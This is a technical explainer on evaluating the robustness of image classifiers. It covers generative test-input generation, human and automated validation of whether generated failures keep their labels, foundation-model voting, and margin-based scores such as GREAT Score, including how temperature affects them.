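In the example, bad images made up 10% of all images but 67% of the recorded failures. Keeping only the failures, as Zhang, Pan and colleagues did for ImageNet-D before their human check, therefore keeps most of the bad images. The share of bad images among recorded failures is higher for better classifiers, and would be 91% at a true error rate of 1%.

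A search for images that the classifier gets wrong can also change what a picture shows, so the original label may no longer be correct. This happened with churches and towers in Zhao and colleagues' search.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured how often this happens. They ran the same search with three types of generator: a GAN, a diffusion model, and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress images into latent codes and rebuild them. For each task and generator, they made 100 starting images and kept those the classifier labelled correctly. The search worked on 25 variants of each latent code at a time. In each round, it kept the ten with the lowest confidence margin, recombined them and added random noise. It stopped when a margin turned negative or after 250 rounds. The search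 doubled the noise after any round without improvement, so classifiers that were harder to fool received more heavily altered images.

They then showed every failure to two people, recruiting 364 in total through Amazon's crowdsourcing service. Each person chose the class they saw or marked the image as not belonging to the task. The table shows how many of the recorded failures both people confirmed as real errors, with the larger of two starting amounts of noise:

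| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

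The search recorded 1,104 failures in total, and people confirmed 363 of them, about a third. The two people disagreed about some of the rest, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet mean little, because it rarely generated a teddy bear or pizza that the classifier recognised in the first place.

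Starting with less noise didn't reliably help. It raised the share of valid images that kept their label from 18% to 58% for the diffusion model's house numbers, but lowered it from 69% to 62% for its CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Different tools damage images in different ways

Riccio and Tonella had earlier compared five tools that look for failures by different means. They fixed one class per task: the digit 5 for handwriting and house numbers, and pizza for ImageNet. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet. Two people judged every image, from a pool of 220, and each survey included an obvious image to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. In each pair below, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of those valid images that kept their label:

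| Tool | What it changes | Digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Pizzas (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels, by adding light or patches | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, by adding faint noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | The latent code | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | The outputs of a generator's early layers | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
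| DeepJanus | The curves of a redrawn digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

A tester has to check both that an image is valid and that it still shows the labelled class. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's house-number images as house numbers, so a check for validity alone would have passed nearly all of them. But only 9% of those recognised images still showed a 5, so only about 8% of the recorded failures were mistakes by the classifier.

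These figures leave out the images on which the two assessors disagreed, between 24% and 32% of the house numbers and half of Sinvad's pizzas. The pizza figures also rest on at most 20 images per tool. Still, the differences on digits are large. Generators can produce clean, convincing digits of the wrong class, whereas adding faint noise to an MNIST image almost never changed the digit it showed.

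Newer methods do better but still lose many labels. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* introduced a method called HyNeA. An auxiliary network steers a diffusion model, and the software adjusts this network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong label, while penalising pixel changes from the starting image. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* compares it with the diffusion version of Maryam and colleagues' search, under the name GIFTbench, and with Mimicry, which blends the latent code of an image with a code from the class that the classifier ranks second. People answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether the intended class was present, and rated the realism of each image:

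| Method | Kept its label | Realism (0 to 1) | "Unsure" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |

Mimicry's result is unsurprising because blending in another class can directly change what the picture shows. HyNeA's advantage came partly from gradients. It passes these back through the classifier and the diffusion model, so a tester can't use it on a classifier available only through an API. Mimicry and GIFTbench need only the classifier's outputs.

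Only 20 people gave valid answers in the study, 11 on one set of images and 9 on the other. Each set had ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, so GIFTbench's figures are based on four images. The annotators' agreement was 0.336, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A tester without gradients can instead keep the search close to the centre of the latent space, where generators produce their most typical images. Merabishvili, Weissl and Stocco (2026) tried this on MNIST in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*. Without the restriction, two annotators accepted 11 of 25 failure-causing images (44%). A moderate restriction raised this to 80%, but a tighter one lowered it to 68%. With samples this small, the difference between 80% and 68% may be chance, but the improvement over 44% is more convincing. The restriction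 also makes the search less likely to find unusual images of a class, which lie further from the centre and may be the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

### Pixel, latent and feature distances

Looking at every image is slow, so testers often use a faster check of whether an image is still similar to others of its class. They can measure its distance from a known image in pixels, in latent space or in a network's learned features. They can also take a majority vote over the labels that other models predict. All of these methods can fail, as can human judgement.

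The simplest check is pixel distance. If a new image differs very little from a photograph with a known label, it probably shows the same thing. But the size of a pixel change is a poor guide to whether the label still applies. Brightening a whole MNIST digit by 0.15 is an L2 change of about 4 and leaves it readable. Turning ten black pixels white is a change of only 3.2, yet it could close the open top of a handwritten 4 and make it a 9. When DLFuzz added faint noise to photographs of house numbers, only half of the valid images kept their label, perhaps partly because these photographs can be hard for people to read even without the noise. They are small and blurry, and often include neighbouring digits. Pixel distance also can't be used for images generated from scratch, because there is no original to compare them with.

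Limiting latent distance allows larger and more natural changes, such as a different handwriting style, but doesn't guarantee that the class stays the same. Sinvad adds noise to one entry of the latent code at a time. Its images of house numbers remain convincing, but most 5s turn into other digits. A latent space that covers all ten digits must have borders between them, and a small step can take a code near a border across it. Buzhinsky and colleagues removed these borders by training a separate generator for each class, though each generator can still produce poor images of its class.

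Tests based on learned features use a network's internal summary of an image, which should be similar for images with similar content. One such test trains an autoencoder on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is invalid. Riccio and Tonella found that two validators of this type, DAIV and SelfOracle, agreed with people 78% of the time on average.

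The validators accepted some invalid images and rejected some valid ones. On ImageNet they accepted every image, including some from Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchworks. The patches had familiar textures, which the autoencoders could rebuild easily. Because the validators rejected nothing, their average accuracy of 87% on ImageNet is just the average share of images that people judged valid. On house numbers, DeepJanus generated digits in plain black and white. People judged 61% of them valid, but SelfOracle accepted only one in a hundred, and people judged that one invalid.

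Other validators measure distance more directly. DeepSVDD, for example, draws a sphere around ordinary images in feature space and rejects any image outside it. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*, point out that invalid images can lie close to ordinary ones in this space. They instead trained a validator on human judgements of the images from Riccio and Tonella's study. Its accuracy was up to 14% higher than the best of six other validators, some based on large language models, and it worked on images from tools it had not seen in training.

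Collecting human judgements for such a validator takes time. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) proposes active learning, in which people label only the images that the validator would learn most from. This reduces the work, but a validator that learns only whether images are valid would still accept a clear 1 labelled as a 5. To catch that error, it would also have to learn which class each image shows.

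Features are more useful for judging a whole set of images. FID, a common measure, compares the features of many generated images with those of many real ones. Across nine settings of HyNeA, the ranking by FID closely matched the ranking by people's realism ratings (Spearman correlation 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings). FID can therefore help a tester choose a generator's settings, but not decide which images to remove.

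### Human judgement

People can see that a 5 has become a 1, but they can't always recognise less familiar classes. The ten classes in the HyNeA study included stingrays, electric rays and three species of shark. An annotator who can't tell a stingray from an electric ray won't notice if a generator has turned one into the other. Several annotators with the same gap in their knowledge would all miss the change and agree with each other.

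The wording of the question can also bias the answers. If annotators are asked "Is there a stingray in this picture?", someone who is unsure may say yes because the question hints at the intended answer. Asking "What does this show?" with a list of classes, as Riccio and Tonella did for digits, avoids that hint.

A different question is whether people can tell that someone has altered the image. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, studied this for unrestricted adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier without any limit on the size of the pixel change. Under their definition, such an image has to meet three conditions:

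1. People still give it the same label as the original.
2. The classifier gives it a different label.
3. People rate it as about equally likely to be unmodified as a real image.

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs all three, but a tester needs only the first two, because a classifier that labels an oddly coloured lizard as something else has still made a mistake.

The study examined the third condition. Its 346 participants each rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The altered images came from six attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel attacks. Three changed colours and three used diffusion models. None of the six attacks produced images that participants rated the same as real ones.

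Fazlija and colleagues counted ratings as the same only if they could show statistically that the averages differed by less than 0.2 points. This is stricter than the usual practice of counting ratings as the same when a test finds no significant difference. Small studies often find no significant difference because they have too few participants. A tester who wants to claim that generated images are as recognisable as photographs should therefore include real photographs in the check and decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable. Real photographs averaged only 0.92 in one of the experiments, well short of "definitely real", so an altered image's rating would mean little without real photographs to compare it with.

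In the first three experiments, Fazlija and colleagues invited 322 people and could use the answers of 196 after testing for colour blindness, understanding and attention. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same task. It consistently flagged images altered by four of the six attacks, so they suggest using it as a first screen before people rate the images.

Hand-checking a subsample is still fairly cheap. Fazlija and colleagues recommend paying about £9 an hour for an 18-minute session of 106 images, or about 2.5 pence per image. At that rate, having two people each check the 135 failures and 100 successes from the earlier example would cost around £12, not counting fees or unusable answers.

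### The vote of other models

Large pretrained models can check far more images than people can. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases a robustness score, FMR, on such a check. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data that others can use for many tasks. FMR measures how well a classifier performs compared with a group of foundation models on images altered to make the classifier fail.

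The images come from VQGAN, a generator that can encode a photograph as a grid of codes and decode it again. For each test photograph, the procedure runs as follows:

1. VQGAN encodes the photograph.
2. The software changes the encoding slightly, with a step size of 0.001, in the direction that makes the tested classifier more wrong.
3. VQGAN decodes the result, and three models vote on what it shows. They are CLIP, CoCa (another model trained on images and captions) and a ConvNeXt network trained to resist pixel attacks.
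4. If the majority still gives the original label, the new image replaces the old one and the loop continues, for up to 50 iterations. Otherwise the software goes back to the last image that passed and stops.

A photograph drops out of the score if even its first altered version fails the vote. Standard accuracy (SA) is the classifier's accuracy on the original photographs, and perturbed accuracy (PA) is its accuracy on the altered images. FMR is their ratio:

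$$\text{FMR} = \frac{\text{PA}}{\text{SA}} \times 100\%$$

The results for ImageNet were:

| Classifier | FMR (%) | PA (%) | SA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with discrete adversarial training | 68.66 | 52.57 | 76.57 |
| Swin | 67.26 | 54.93 | 81.67 |
| Twins | 57.71 | 46.47 | 80.53 |
| Visformer | 57.22 | 45.71 | 79.88 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.38 | 45.44 | 82.05 |
| DeiT | 52.41 | 41.18 | 78.57 |
| ViT | 48.02 | 39.57 | 82.40 |
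| ResNet50 | 40.11 | 30.59 | 76.26 |

ViT and Swin have similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, but Swin's FMR is 19 points higher. The first row shows how much training matters. The same ResNet50 design moved from the bottom of the table to the top after training on adversarial changes to an image's codes. This training resembles the test, which may explain part of the gain. Replacing VQGAN with other generators hardly changed the scores, and ResNet50 stayed between about 40 and 42.

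#### What an API tester can use

The search needs the tested classifier's gradients, so someone testing through an API would have to use images made against an open model, as with APT. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried something similar on CIFAR-10 when they made images against one ResNet and tested other networks on them. The other networks did worse on these images than on ordinary photographs, with FMRs of 59 to 71, compared with 54 for the original ResNet.

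Images made against one classifier can make another look much more robust than it is. An adversarially trained network had an FMR of 96 on images made against an ordinary network, but only 66 on images made against itself.

#### What the ratio hides

Dividing by standard accuracy can reverse the ranking of two classifiers by their accuracy on the altered images. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 50% to 40% has an FMR of 80, while one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 56% has an FMR of 70, although it classifies more of the altered images correctly.

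Each classifier is also tested on its own set of altered images, and some sets may be harder than others. Zhang, Liu and colleagues respond by showing that FMR and perturbed accuracy correlate strongly when all the networks are tested on the same images. This is weak evidence that the comparison is fair. FMR is perturbed accuracy divided by a number that varied little among these networks (from 91% to 95%), so the two would have correlated strongly either way.

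#### How the voters shape the score

A vote, like the CLIP filter that Dünkel and colleagues examined, can make a test easier by removing its hardest images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on nine broad ImageNet classes. With the normal step size, every image passed, and the FMR was 27 for primates and 24 overall. When they made the steps 100 times as large, only 48% of the primate images passed, compared with 96% of the bird images. The FMR rose to 62 on the remaining primate images and 30 overall. They suggest that CLIP recognises only easy pictures of primates because its training data contained an uneven mix of subjects.

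The normal step size thus avoids losing images, but it doesn't show that the voters are right about the ones they accept. The scores come without a human check of the labels. If the voters accept an altered image that no longer shows its class, a correct prediction of what it does show counts as an error.

A vote also favours classifiers that resemble the voters. Suppose 100 altered images all still show their class, but the voters get 20 of them wrong and reject them. Two classifiers, A and B, each get 20 of the 100 wrong. A was trained on data similar to the voters', and 15 of its mistakes are on rejected images. Only 4 of B's mistakes are. On the 80 remaining images, A has 5 errors (6%) and B has 16 (20%), although they are equally accurate on all 100.

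Zhang, Liu and colleagues accept that the voting models have their own bias, but argue that using them is better than relying on one fixed dataset. They support this with a proof that estimates based on many datasets vary less than estimates based on one. The proof assumes that each dataset's errors are independent and average out to zero. Models trained on similar internet photographs might well share errors, and adding more such models would not remove them. The same concern arises when an audit of a face-analysis service uses another classifier to label its synthetic faces.

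It is hard to tell from the published scores how large this advantage is. One of the three voters is a ConvNeXt, yet the ConvNeXt that Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested ranked only mid-table. That is some evidence against a strong effect, although a single voter can't decide a majority, and this one was trained differently from the tested model. An API tester usually doesn't know the classifier's design or training data, so they can't tell which voters it resembles, but they can look at a random sample of the rejected images. If many of those still show their class, the vote has removed fair test images, and the tester should put them back before comparing classifiers.

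## Turning the replies into a robustness score

Once the tester has removed the bad images, each remaining image has an intended class and a reply from the classifier. The simplest measure for one image is whether the predicted label is correct. For an edited image or a noisy copy, the tester can also record whether the label differs from the original's predicted label. The confidence margin also shows how close the result was.

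Counting changed labels doesn't require knowing the correct class, as long as the edit hasn't altered it. However, a changed label can be a correction, as when a classifier labels a photograph of a husky "wolf" and a snowier version "husky". A classifier that labels both images "wolf" is wrong each time, but its label hasn't changed.

### GREAT Score step by step

GREAT Score is an average of confidence margins. For an image $G(z)$ that the generator made for class $c$, Li and colleagues define a local score:

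$$g(G(z)) = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \cdot \max\Big\{ f_c(G(z)) - \max_{k \neq c} f_k(G(z)),\; 0 \Big\}$$

Here $f_k$ is the classifier's confidence in class $k$. The difference inside the curly brackets is the confidence margin, and the outer maximum replaces a negative margin with zero. The factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, about 1.2533, comes from a theorem that Li and colleagues use to claim that the score is a certified lower bound. Since a margin can't exceed 1, the local score lies between 0 and 1.2533.

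The algorithm needs a classifier, a generator that accepts a class label, and a number of images $N$. It then runs as follows:

1. Pick a class $y$ at random.
2. Draw a random latent code $z$ and generate an image of class $y$.
3. Send the image to the classifier and read its confidence in every class.
4. Subtract the highest confidence among the other classes from the confidence in $y$. Replace a negative result with zero, multiply by 1.2533 and record the answer.
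5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are $N$ recorded numbers, and take their mean.

Suppose $N$ is 3 and the classifier knows cats, dogs and foxes:

| Intended class | Confidence in cat | Dog | Fox | Margin | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1.053 |
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Fox | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

The GREAT Score is the mean of the last column, 0.393. The classifier mistook the fox for a dog with some confidence, but the image would have received the same score if the mistake had been narrow.

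Li and colleagues used 500 generated images to score 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, all trained to resist attacks. The scores ranged from 0.112 to 0.583. On 500 real test photographs, 15 of the 17 scored lower and the other two scored the same. Rebuffi_extra, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy, scored 0.507 on generated images and 0.465 on photographs. The generated images therefore seem to have been slightly easier. Buzhinsky and colleagues saw signs of the opposite with celebrity faces, so a tester can't assume that the generator shifts the score in a particular direction.

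### When the API returns only a label

Some of these measures need only labels:

| Measure | Does the tester need the correct class? | Is a label enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Changed label | No | Yes, for the original and its variant |
| Failure rate, overall or by class | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence margin | Yes | No |
| GREAT Score | Yes | No, but labels give an upper limit |

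A correct answer adds at most 1.2533 to the total and a wrong one adds nothing, so GREAT Score has an upper limit of 1.2533 times accuracy. In the example, the classifier got two of three images right, so a tester with only labels would know that the score was at most 0.836. The actual score was less than half of that, so the limit isn't much help.

### Softmax, sigmoid and temperature

Margins also depend on how the classifier converts its logits into confidences. Unlike softmax, the sigmoid function converts each logit separately:

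$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For logits of 4, 2 and 1, where the first class is correct, the two functions give very different margins:

| Function | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Sigmoid | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Lowering the temperature increases this image's margin under softmax but reduces it under sigmoid. With sigmoid, logits of 4 and 2 both give confidences near 1, and a lower temperature pushes both closer to 1. If the second logit were negative, a lower temperature would push its sigmoid confidence towards 0 and increase the margin.

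Sigmoid also depends on the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 3 from each logit leaves every softmax confidence the same but raises the sigmoid margin at temperature 1 from 0.10 to 0.46. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses this property of softmax in a proof. The logarithm of a softmax confidence equals the logit plus a constant that all classes share, so subtracting one logarithm from another cancels the constant. In the example, ln(0.844/0.114) is 2, the gap between the first two logits. A tester who receives exact softmax confidences can therefore recover the gaps between logits, divided by the owner's chosen temperature. The tester can't recover the logits' overall level, and so can't calculate the sigmoid margins.

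Li and colleagues used sigmoid for CIFAR-10 and softmax for ImageNet, where they found that sigmoid made the score degenerate with 1,000 classes. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not on the same scale.

Applying sigmoid and then softmax with a temperature fitted to attack results raised Rebuffi_extra's score from 0.507 to 1.216. This didn't change the label any classifier gave to any image, but it put all 17 classifiers' scores between 0.909 and 1.216 and changed their order. The classifier with the highest original score, 0.583, fell to joint sixth.

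*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) kept the sigmoid and raised the temperature to 2.70. Rebuffi_extra's score fell from 0.465 to 0.330, while that of another classifier, Engstrom2019, doubled from 0.126 to 0.252. Engstrom2019's score probably rose because its leading logits were often large and positive, as in the table above, so a higher temperature separated their confidences.

### How a low temperature turns the score into accuracy

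Under softmax, the margin at temperature $T$ between the correct class $c$ and its strongest rival $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{z_c/T} - e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the term for the largest logit outgrows all the others. If that logit belongs to the correct class, the margin approaches 1. If it belongs to another class, the margin is negative and the score counts it as zero. Each correct answer then contributes 1.2533 and each wrong answer contributes zero, so, except for exact ties, GREAT Score approaches 1.2533 times accuracy.

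The three images from the earlier example show how this happens. Temperature 1 here means the API's original setting:

| Temperature | Cat margin | Dog margin | Fox (counted as) | GREAT Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.84 |

The last score is 1.2533 times two thirds. The score more than triples from the top row to the bottom row, but the classifier is no harder to fool. Changing the temperature does not change the predicted class of any image, original or altered, so every decision boundary (the border in image space where the predicted class changes) and every minimal adversarial perturbation stays the same.

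An API's owner could therefore raise its GREAT Score by lowering the temperature. At a very low temperature, a fragile classifier and a robust one with the same accuracy would get the same score. A tester can change the temperature of softmax confidences by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1, which is how the table's figures were produced. But the tester still wouldn't know which temperature the owner started from, and so couldn't put two unknown APIs on a common scale.

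One way round this is to divide by another gap between logits. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) includes such a measure, the difference-of-logits ratio, among the loss functions it analyses. With the sign reversed, so that correct answers are positive, it is

$$\frac{z_c - \max_{k \neq c} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 this gives 2/3 at any temperature, because the temperature cancels. A tester can compute it from logarithms of softmax confidences, provided that the API returns the correct class and the top three, without rounding them to zero.

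A drawback of the ratio is that it depends on the third class. If the third logit fell from 1 to −6, the ratio would drop from 0.67 to 0.20, although the gap between the first two classes would stay the same. The ratio removes the effect of temperature but still doesn't measure how much the pixels have to change.

### When a larger margin means a larger distance

To convert a margin into a pixel distance, a tester would need to know the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most the margin can fall per unit of L2 change to the image. If an image has a margin of $q$, no change smaller than $q/L$ can bring that margin to zero. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits earlier work with formalising this link.

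For example, a classifier with a margin of 0.8 and a Lipschitz constant of 4 is guaranteed to keep the same prediction for image changes of size up to 0.2. A classifier with a margin of 0.4 and a constant of 0.5 has the same guarantee for changes up to 0.8. Someone testing both through an API would see only the margins, and might wrongly conclude that the first classifier is more robust.

#### Margin consistency within one classifier

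Margins might still show which images are easiest to attack within a single classifier. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a classifier margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins (the gap between the two largest logits) are always further from the decision boundary. It proves that a classifier is margin-consistent exactly when, for every attack size, there is a cut-off in logit margin with all the vulnerable images below it and all the robust ones above it. If even two images are in the wrong order, no cut-off works for some attack size.

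They tested 19 CIFAR-10 and 13 CIFAR-100 classifiers, all adversarially trained (CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes). For each of 10,000 test photographs, they used an attack to estimate the L∞ distance to the nearest boundary. They then ranked the photographs by distance and by logit margin, and compared the two rankings using the Kendall correlation. This is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.75 means that about seven pairs in eight are in the same order.

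| Classifiers | Distance measured in | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 on CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| The other 2 on CIFAR-10 (DI0 and XU80) | L∞ | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | L∞ | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| 10 on CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| 5 on ImageNet | L∞ | 0.63 to 0.78 |

For DI0 and XU80, the two failures, a cut-off that caught 95% of the images vulnerable to a change of 8/255 also flagged over 80% of the safe images, compared with between 13% and 33% for the other CIFAR-10 classifiers. Both were trained with methods designed to push images away from the decision boundary. That might be why they failed, but an L2 classifier from the same research as DI0 had a correlation of 0.66, so the pattern isn't reliable. Robust accuracy didn't help to predict which classifiers would be margin-consistent either.

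Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when a network's internal features roughly preserve distances between images near the boundary, up to a constant factor. A low Lipschitz constant limits how fast margins can change, but the margins of two images can still be in the wrong order.

Margin consistency lets a tester estimate robust accuracy while attacking only a few hundred images. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 of 10,000 photographs, picked at random, and chose the logit margin threshold that best separated the vulnerable images from the rest. They then counted how many of the 10,000 the classifier got right with a margin above that threshold. For most of the classifiers, the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack on average, even with 300 attacked images. It was inaccurate for DI0 and XU80. A tester could try this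 through an API with Square Attack, but at 5,000 queries per image, attacking 500 images could take up to 2.5 million queries.

The attacked images are necessary because the same logit margin can indicate different levels of robustness in different classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the cut-off for a change of 8/255 ranged from 1.20 to 11.04, so an image with a logit margin of 3 would count as safe in one classifier and vulnerable in another. The classifier with the highest cut-off was the least robust of the 19, with a robust accuracy of 37%, compared with 51% for the classifier with the lowest cut-off. This evidence supports comparing images within a classifier, whereas GREAT Score compares classifiers with each other.

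The evidence also concerns logit margins, which can rank images differently from confidence margins. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives one image softmax confidences of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, with the other seven near zero. It gives another image 0.20 for one class, 0.10 for each of eight others and near zero for the last. The first image has the larger confidence margin (0.15 against 0.10), but the second has the larger logit margin (0.69 against 0.32). A tester who wants to rely on margin consistency should therefore convert confidences to logit margins. All the images in the study were real photographs or attacks on them, so it is unknown how well the correlations hold for generated images.

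#### Later evidence from ordinary networks

Many commercial classifiers may have had no adversarial training, and the evidence for such classifiers is less encouraging. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short attack could reveal which networks would fail under a longer one. They studied 42 pretrained vision networks, most of them without adversarial training, and kept each network fixed while training only a final layer to recognise 100 ImageNet classes.

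Their method divides all margins by a scale computed from the gradient. For each correctly classified image, the scale is the drop in logit margin that an attack of the permitted size would cause if the margin kept falling at its initial rate. Three numbers, which Huang and colleagues call margin-drop coordinates, then describe the image:

- Margin slack ($\lambda$) is the original margin divided by the scale.
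- One-step shortfall ($\kappa$) is how far the actual drop after one attack step falls short of the predicted drop, divided by the scale.
- Drift ($\rho$) is the extra drop that a repeated attack achieves beyond the single step, divided by the scale.

The image survives the attack if

$$\lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho > 0$$

Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and a scale of 1. One step lowers the margin by 0.7, and ten steps lower it by 1.9. Then $\lambda = 2$, $\kappa = 0.3$ and $\rho = 1.2$, so the result is 0.1 and the image just survives. If 200 steps lower the margin by 2.3, the drift $\rho$ rises to 1.6 and the image fails. The arbitrary size of the logits doesn't affect the coordinates, because doubling all the logits would also double the margin, the scale and every drop.

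One network kept 60.1% of its correct answers under a 10-step attack but only 8.4% under a 200-step attack, while another lost only 2 percentage points. Across the 42 networks, median drift in the short attack had a Spearman correlation of 0.811 with the later loss. The correlation was −0.006 for the share of images that survived the short attack and −0.020 for margin slack, so the size of the original margin, even after correcting for scale, barely predicted which networks would fail.

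This doesn't contradict Ngnawé and colleagues, who compared images within a classifier and used the distance to the boundary. Huang and colleagues compared networks and used the loss between two attacks of the same size. They also examined four pairs of robust and ordinary networks of the same design. The robust networks had much more margin slack, by 4 to 39 units, and lost nothing when the attack became longer. A very large margin relative to the gradient therefore seems to protect a network, although smaller differences between ordinary networks aren't very informative. An API tester can't measure the scale or the drift, because both need gradients.

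### Ways of combining the images

The ranking of two classifiers can depend on how the tester combines the margins, even when the tester has good margins for every image. Suppose classifiers A and B are each tested on two images of cats and two of dogs. A has a margin of 0.5 on every image. B gets one cat wrong and has margins of 0.3 on the other cat and 0.9 and 0.8 on the dogs.

| Summary | A | B | Which looks better? |
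|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (GREAT Score) | 0.63 | 0.63 | Neither |
| Share of images with a local score above 0.3 | 100% | 75% | A |
| Share of images with a local score above 0.7 | 0% | 50% | B |
| Failure rate | 0% | 25% | A |
| Score of the worst class | 0.63 | 0.19 | A |

The mean uses every margin, but strong results on some images can hide failures on others. The share of images with margins above a threshold shows more of this variation and resembles robust accuracy, which is also the share of images that pass a fixed test. Li and colleagues plot this share for a range of thresholds alongside robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The area under such a curve from 0 to 1.2533 equals the GREAT Score, so the curve gives the mean and also shows how the margins are distributed. The weakness of this measure is that changing the temperature moves images across the thresholds.

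Failure rate doesn't distinguish narrow successes from clear ones, but it needs only labels and doesn't depend on temperature. It is therefore the safest of these summaries for comparing services when an API's temperature is unknown, although it doesn't measure robustness to small pixel changes. The worst-class score is useful when failure on one class would be serious, such as pedestrians in a self-driving system.

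### GF-Score and the weakest class

Shah and colleagues split GREAT Score into a separate score for each class. The score $\hat{\Omega}_k$ for class $k$ is the mean local score of its $n_k$ images, and the overall score is a weighted average:

$$\hat{\Omega} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\hat{\Omega}_k$$

In the earlier three-image example, the class scores are 1.053 for cat, 0.125 for dog and 0 for fox, and their average is again 0.393. Shah and colleagues report that the two sides of the equation matched exactly for all 22 classifiers they tested. Because the equation is true of any average, this confirms only that their software works.

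They then summarise the differences between classes in four ways:

- The Robustness Disparity Index (RDI) is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient (NRGC) adapts a standard measure of income inequality. It is the average difference between pairs of class scores, divided by twice their mean, and is 0 when all classes are equal.
- Worst-Case Class Robustness (WCR) is the lowest class score.
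- The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score (FP-GREAT) is the mean class score minus a penalty, $\lambda$ times the RDI. Here $\lambda$ is a weight that the tester chooses, and Shah and colleagues set it to 0.5.

These are the results for three of the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers, without any change of temperature:

| Measure | Rebuffi_extra | Augustin2020 | Engstrom2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.126 |
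| Automobile | 0.616 | 0.652 | 0.232 |
| Cat | 0.283 | 0.218 | 0.038 |
| Dog | 0.368 | 0.336 | 0.024 |
| RDI | 0.333 | 0.435 | 0.234 |
| NRGC | 0.135 | 0.142 | 0.327 |
| WCR | 0.283 | 0.218 | 0.024 |
| FP-GREAT | 0.298 | 0.271 | 0.009 |

"Cat" was the weakest class for 13 of the 17 classifiers, and "dog" for the other four. "Automobile" was the strongest for ten. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the images themselves, because cats and dogs look alike while vehicles are distinctive. That seems plausible, since the classifiers were trained in many different ways. The finding probably applies more to photographs than to generated images, because although the paper mentions both, its overall scores closely match those that Li and colleagues obtained on real test images.

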